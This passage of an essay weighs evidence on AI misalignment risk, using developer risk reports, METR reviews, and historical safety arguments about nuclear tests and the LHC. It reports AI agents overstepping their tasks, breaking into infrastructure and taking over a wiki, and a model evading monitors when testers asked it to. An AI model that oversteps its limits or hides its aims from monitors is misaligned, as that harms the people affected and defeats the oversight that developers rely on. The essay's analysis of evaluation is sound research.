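They disagree only about how often such things happen in a world where AI turns out fine. Even if the sceptic accepted the ratio of 3, she would reach only 0.36%.

The three incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic are also weaker evidence than they seem. All of them happened during tests of hacking ability in which agents reached the open internet. If the concerned reader multiplied her odds by 3 for each incident, she would go from 20% to 87%, but she would be double counting unless the incidents had separate causes.

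Tests that remove the conditions the sceptic blames could help decide between the readers. The existing evidence is mixed. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that customers get, which favours the sceptic. AISI's agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, which favours the concerned reader. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra was better at controlling the reasoning it writes out, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors.

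A clearer sign would be an agent that has a solvable task, an explicit ban and normal safeguards, but still pursues an aim that doesn't help with the task, such as securing computing power for later, and hides this from people. Suppose the concerned reader gives a 40% chance that somebody finds such a case within two years, and the sceptic gives 5%. A find would favour the concerned reader's view by 8 to 1. Two years without a find would favour the sceptic's view by about 1.6 to 1, or by 1.2 to 1 if monitors would catch only half of such cases. Better monitoring would make the absence of a find stronger evidence, which gives both readers a reason to want it.

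### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the danger from misaligned models. In February 2026 it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it again rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, found no new cause for concern. Three weeks later, its *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited the recent cyber incidents, so Anthropic, at least, treated them as evidence of higher risk, with a likelihood ratio above 1.

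These ratings depend heavily on the absence of observed misbehavior. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the reasoning in the August report. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research or running itself on outside computers. For each, it argues that the misalignment is unlikely or that its staff would probably catch it. Much of this argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If that is right, the absence of visible plotting is good evidence that the models are not plotting.

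The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on the chance that monitors would have detected a problem. Someone who starts with a 10% credence that a model hides dangerous aims, and thinks monitors would have caught this 90% of the time, should lower that credence to about 1% after a clean record. If monitors would have caught it only 30% of the time, she should lower it to about 7%. As models get better at evading monitors, the same clean record becomes weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report the possibility that it has underestimated its models' covert abilities.

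METR has checked some of these ratings. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so the argument relied partly on a trial. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but still affirmed that the risk was low.

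METR's agreement adds some support, because its reviewers could have found serious flaws in the reasoning. But Anthropic and METR both judged the risk "low" from largely the same evidence.

### Two earlier arguments made before the act

Physicists have twice had to judge whether something would destroy the world before they did it. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe did the calculations and concluded that this would not happen. The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945.

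Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. A fire can spread only if it gains more than it loses. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected, and losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, reached its minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature no existing bomb could reach. They thought a further effect would raise the losses there. They also wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made more work highly desirable.

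The checks were not very independent. Teller raised the alarm and then co-wrote the reassurance, Bethe belonged to the same small circle, and wartime secrecy kept everyone else out. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe said this was a misunderstanding and that there had never been such a probability. Physicists could, however, measure some of the quantities in the argument. In the 1950s, when much larger hydrogen bombs revived the question, physicists at Oak Ridge used a particle accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei react.

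CERN, the European laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, faced a public version of the problem. Answering the fear of black holes, its physicists said that the best-established theories predict none at the collider's energies, and that any which did form should evaporate at once. Their main reassurance came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. To match the collider's planned energy of 14 TeV (a unit of particle energy), a cosmic-ray proton striking a proton at rest in the air needs

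14² / (2 × 0.00094) ≈ 100,000 TeV

where 0.00094 TeV is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Many cosmic rays have more than that. CERN's safety group estimated in 2008 that nature had already run the equivalent of about a hundred thousand of the collider's whole research programmes on the Earth.

Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect comparison because whatever they produce flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while some products of a head-on collision in a collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even fast black holes. Astronomers see very old ones, which would not exist if cosmic rays regularly made black holes that grew quickly.

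Here too the checkers were close to the people they checked. Four of the five members of the 2008 safety group worked at CERN, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper on dense stars, so the report and the paper were not independent opinions. CERN then had a committee of outside scientists review the report. They were mostly physicists too, but their salaries did not depend on the laboratory, and because the papers were public, any physicist could look for a mistake. The arguments were more independent than the people, because the argument from old stars would still hold if the theory of evaporation were wrong. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a reassurance made of several arguments fails only if all of them are unsound.

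Neither kind of support is available for advanced AI. No known law limits what a capable system can do in the way that energy loss limits a fire, and there is no natural precedent for machines that can overpower people. Outsiders can read the developers' arguments but see only part of the evidence. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

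### Only the survived cases have historians

Both physics arguments reached the right conclusion, but this is weak evidence that careful calculation by experts can be trusted in general. Nobody could have written the history of a case in which such a calculation was fatally wrong. Even if survivors may count their survival as evidence, as Thomas argues, there are only two cases. If arguments like these failed fatally one time in ten, people would still survive two of them 81% of the time. The chance of survival would fall to about 5% after 28 cases.

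Calculations that failed without killing everyone are more instructive. In 1954 American weapon designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. The bomb released 15 because one form of lithium in it, which they had treated as inert, took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Specialists at the field's leading laboratory were wrong by a factor of 2.5, more than the smallest safety factor in the calculation about the atmosphere. That calculation used generous assumptions and was sound, but Castle Bravo shows how large specialists' errors can be. The July attack on Hugging Face also followed an error that people survived. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs, judged that the test could go on, and later published what they had missed.

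The record is also incomplete because nobody finds out whether people were right to abandon a project when an argument persuaded them it was dangerous. Historians can study only acts that somebody judged safe and that turned out to be safe enough.

### How far a bandit model fits

A bandit model now fits the middle steps of the case fairly well, because testers can run an agent, see whether it oversteps, and run it again. A community of testers could also make the mistake that Zollman's researchers made. If agents with normal safeguards take a dangerous action once in a thousand runs, a laboratory that tries a hundred runs has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous action and may decide to test something else. It helps if other evaluators haven't drawn the same conclusion from the same hundred runs. METR, AISI and the developers' own teams are partly separate in this way.

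Three of the five assumptions behind Zollman's model hold only in part. Results are visible only when companies disclose them. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. METR let the companies in its risk assessment withdraw silently before it published anything. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Trials are not independent, because a few developers with similar methods produce nearly all the models. The two readers of the Hugging Face attack also interpret the results differently.

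Belief affects testing in an unfamiliar direction here, because alarming results can stop the tests that would show how alarming they were. After its own incidents, for example, Anthropic suspended some evaluations and higher-risk training environments. This was a sensible precaution, but after such a suspension someone has to build safer ways of testing before more evidence can be gathered.

The arms also change while people are learning about them. Statisticians call this a non-stationary bandit and usually advise giving old results less weight. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Tests of how well people can stop today's agents go out of date in the same way, so the fourth step keeps getting evidence about models from a few months ago.

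If an AI system could defeat every attempt to stop it, testers would get one result and could not use it to choose again. Developers can approach that point by testing weaker systems and using stricter controls than necessary, much as Konopinski and his colleagues assumed a more reactive atmosphere than the real one. But developers have no arm to pull to find out whether that margin is wide enough for the next system, or whether people could recover if it were not.
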